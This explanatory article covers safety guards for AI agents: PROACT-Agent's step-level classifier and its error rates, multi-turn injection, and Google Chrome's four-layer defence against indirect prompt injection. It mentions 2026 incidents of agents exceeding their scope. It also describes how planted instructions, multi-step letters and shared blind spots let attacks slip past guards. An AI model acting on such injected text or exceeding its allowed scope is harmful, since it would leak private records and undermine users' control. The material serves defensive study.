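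The guard's effect on harmless runs matters as much as its effect on attacks, because a guard that ended every run after the first tool result would also stop nearly all of these attacks. PROACT-Agent wrongly stopped 7 of 97 harmless runs, or 7.2% (95% confidence interval about 3.5% to 14%). Jia and colleagues don't report how many harmless tasks the agent completed with or without the guard. At the clinic, most stopped runs would be false alarms if attacks were as rare as 1 in 1,000, as in the earlier example.

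The guard's position suits AgentDojo, because it can stop the run before the model follows an instruction planted in a tool result. But it doesn't check the user's first message on its own, and Jia and colleagues acknowledge that it can't undo a tool call that has already returned a result. If the caller himself tricked the assistant into sending a record straight away, the guard would check the exchange only after the record was sent, so the clinic would still need a gate before the tool.

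PROACT-Agent's three stages are steps in preparing its training data. The first splits each recorded run into a series of partial runs, so that the guard learns when to stop. The second adds explanations and corrects inconsistent labels. The third adapts the English examples for Chinese users, for example by replacing Instagram with RedNote. The team removed one stage at a time and tested the guard on partial runs:

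| Training data | Unsafe cases caught | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| All three stages | 95.7% | 93.2% |
| Complete runs only | 92.7% | 93.7% |
| No explanations or label correction | 92.0% | 91.7% |
| Literal translation into Chinese | 97.8% | 85.9% |

The first two stages helped the guard catch more unsafe cases. Adapting the examples mainly reduced false alarms, but it also made the guard miss a few more unsafe cases.

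### Why checks fail

**Attacks spread over several turns.** Each message can look harmless when the conversation as a whole is not. PROACT-Agent's definition makes this precise. Let Pₜ be everything in the run up to step t, and let R(Pₜ) be 1 if the agent should stop and 0 if it may continue. The first unsafe step is the one where

R(Pₜ) = 1, and R(Pₖ) = 0 for every k < t

For example, a letter might ask the clinic to add a new specialist to the patient's contacts. A week later, another letter might ask it to send the record to "the specialist on file". If a check covers only the second letter, the request may look ordinary.

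Jia and colleagues tested their guard on two sets of recorded runs that they hadn't used for training. It flagged the first unsafe step in 91.8% of unsafe runs, compared with 62.9% for Qwen3Guard and 64.7% for TS-Guard, two guard models that the team used as released. The guard reads the whole run, which took a median of 0.47 seconds overall but 1.16 seconds when the input was longer than 6,000 tokens. The team also capped its training examples at 4,096 tokens, so performance on very long runs is less certain.

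**Harmful actions can follow from innocent text.** MSRB pairs "Pour water onto the toaster using a mug" with the same request about plants. Neither sentence contains an injection, an insult or any attempt to change the agent's rules. The danger comes from what water does to a toaster, so the wording gives a classifier trained on the language of attacks no basis for flagging it. Emergency classifiers have a similar problem when a caller describes a serious symptom as a routine matter.

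The tool-choice and execution tests contained no hostile text to find. Input classifiers also don't look for what happened in the 2026 incidents where agents exceeded their scope without any injected text. A check on the action can still help. For agents doing authorised security tests, OpenAI recommends comparing each sensitive call's target, arguments, identity and time with the approved scope. The same check would stop a clinic assistant from opening the records of patients who aren't on the line, whatever caused the attempt.

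**Errors shared by the classifier and the model.** A guard adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the agent. PROACT-Agent's guard and the agent it protected were both Qwen models, and so were two of the four models that voted on the labels for the guard's training and test data. If these models share a blind spot, the guard and the labels could be wrong in the same way, and the guard would still score well. Jia and colleagues haven't had a group of people check the labels systematically. The AgentDojo attack results don't have this problem, because the benchmark has its own tests for whether an attack succeeded.

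Detection also falls when attackers adapt to a classifier, and Jia and colleagues caution that no safety classifier is entirely immune to sophisticated evasion.

**False flags can stop useful work.** On one of the unfamiliar sets of runs, Qwen3Guard and TS-Guard each flagged about 27% of the safe steps. PROACT-Agent flagged 4.7%, which would still interrupt many long runs because the agent is checked at every step. S³'s six checks raised no false alarms on its harmless test cases, but those cases closely matched the hazards the rules covered, so they are a poor guide to everyday requests.

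The harm from a false flag depends on the response. PROACT-Agent ends the run, so the caller would lose his appointment, whereas the clinic's controller would block only the record. A narrow response like this makes a sensitive classifier's false flags more tolerable.

### Chrome's four layers

Google's design for protecting agents in its Chrome browser combines a parallel classifier with three other layers (Parker, 2025, *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*). The agents can click and type on the user's behalf. The main model, called the planner, reads web pages and chooses each action. Google trains the planner on known attacks and uses prompting techniques that favour the user's instructions over text on a page, but still treats it as vulnerable.

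While the planner works, a classifier checks every page the agent sees for indirect injections. If it finds content that deliberately targets the model, the browser blocks actions based on that content. This is close to the five-step pattern, and it covers pages that a check on the first message would miss. Parker concedes that the classifier "cannot flag everything" that might influence the model with malicious intent.

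After the planner chooses an action, a second model called the User Alignment Critic checks whether the action serves the user's stated goal. The critic receives a description of the action but no unfiltered page text, so text on a page can't reach it directly. This reduces the risk that one injection misleads both models.

A mistaken rejection doesn't have to end the task, because the critic sends feedback to the planner, which can try another plan. After repeated failures, the planner can return control to the user.

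The planner and the critic aren't completely separate, because Google built both with Gemini and they may share errors. The critic also has less context. It should reject a bank transfer when the user asked for a T-shirt, but it may not detect that a page has caused the planner to buy the wrong shirt. It mainly checks whether an action fits the user's goal, so it is also a weak defence against a user whose goal is harmful.

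Chrome's design limits which sites the agent may use by keeping two lists for each task. The agent may read from sites on the first list, and may read from and act on sites on the second. A separate component that doesn't see untrusted page content decides which sites are relevant. If a shopping page contains an advert from an unrelated site, the browser doesn't send the advert to the model.

These limits reduce the harm when every classifier has missed an attack, including one spread over several pages. A misled agent can't open the user's email if the task is to buy a shirt. The browser also restricts web addresses written by the model to known public ones, because an address can carry private data. But the limits don't help when the attack is on a site the task needs, such as in a customer review on the shop's own page. Google's first version was simpler than the full design and tracked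 only the list of sites where the agent may both read and act.

**User confirmation.** The agent asks the user before it opens certain sensitive sites, such as banking or medical sites, and before it signs in with a saved password. The browser recognises sensitive sites by checking the address against a list, and the model never gets direct access to the passwords. The agent should also stop before it makes a purchase or payment or sends a message, and either ask permission or have the user complete the step.

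Confirmation depends on the action, so it can catch harmful actions that don't involve suspicious text. It can also catch the model's mistakes. But Parker writes only that the agent "will try to pause" before actions like purchases, and Google is still improving how accurately the agent recognises these actions. A user who is used to approving everything may also approve an attack.

| Layer | Weakness it addresses | What may still get through |
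|---|---|---|
| Page classifier | Hostile text that arrives after the first message | Injections that it doesn't recognise |
| Action checker | One injection misleading both the planner and its guard | A plausible action with harmful details |
| Site limits | Attacks over several pages, and leaks to other sites | Attacks on a site that the task needs |
| User confirmation | Harmful actions without suspicious text | Actions the agent doesn't recognise as sensitive, and careless approvals |

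The clinic could adapt all four layers. The injection classifier would check the letter, and the action checker would receive only the caller's request and the proposed tool call. A list of approved addresses would replace the site limits and catch a changed address, which MAS-Guard's third expert could miss. The controller would read the address back to the caller before sending anything. None of these layers checks for chest pain, so the clinic would still need its emergency classifier.

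Parker doesn't report how often Chrome's layers stop attacks, individually or together, or how often they interrupt harmless tasks. Google measures attack success internally. Its automated system generates malicious test sites, and engineers use the results to check whether a change has made the agent easier to attack. Google also offers up to $20,000 to outside researchers who demonstrate a breach of the security boundaries.
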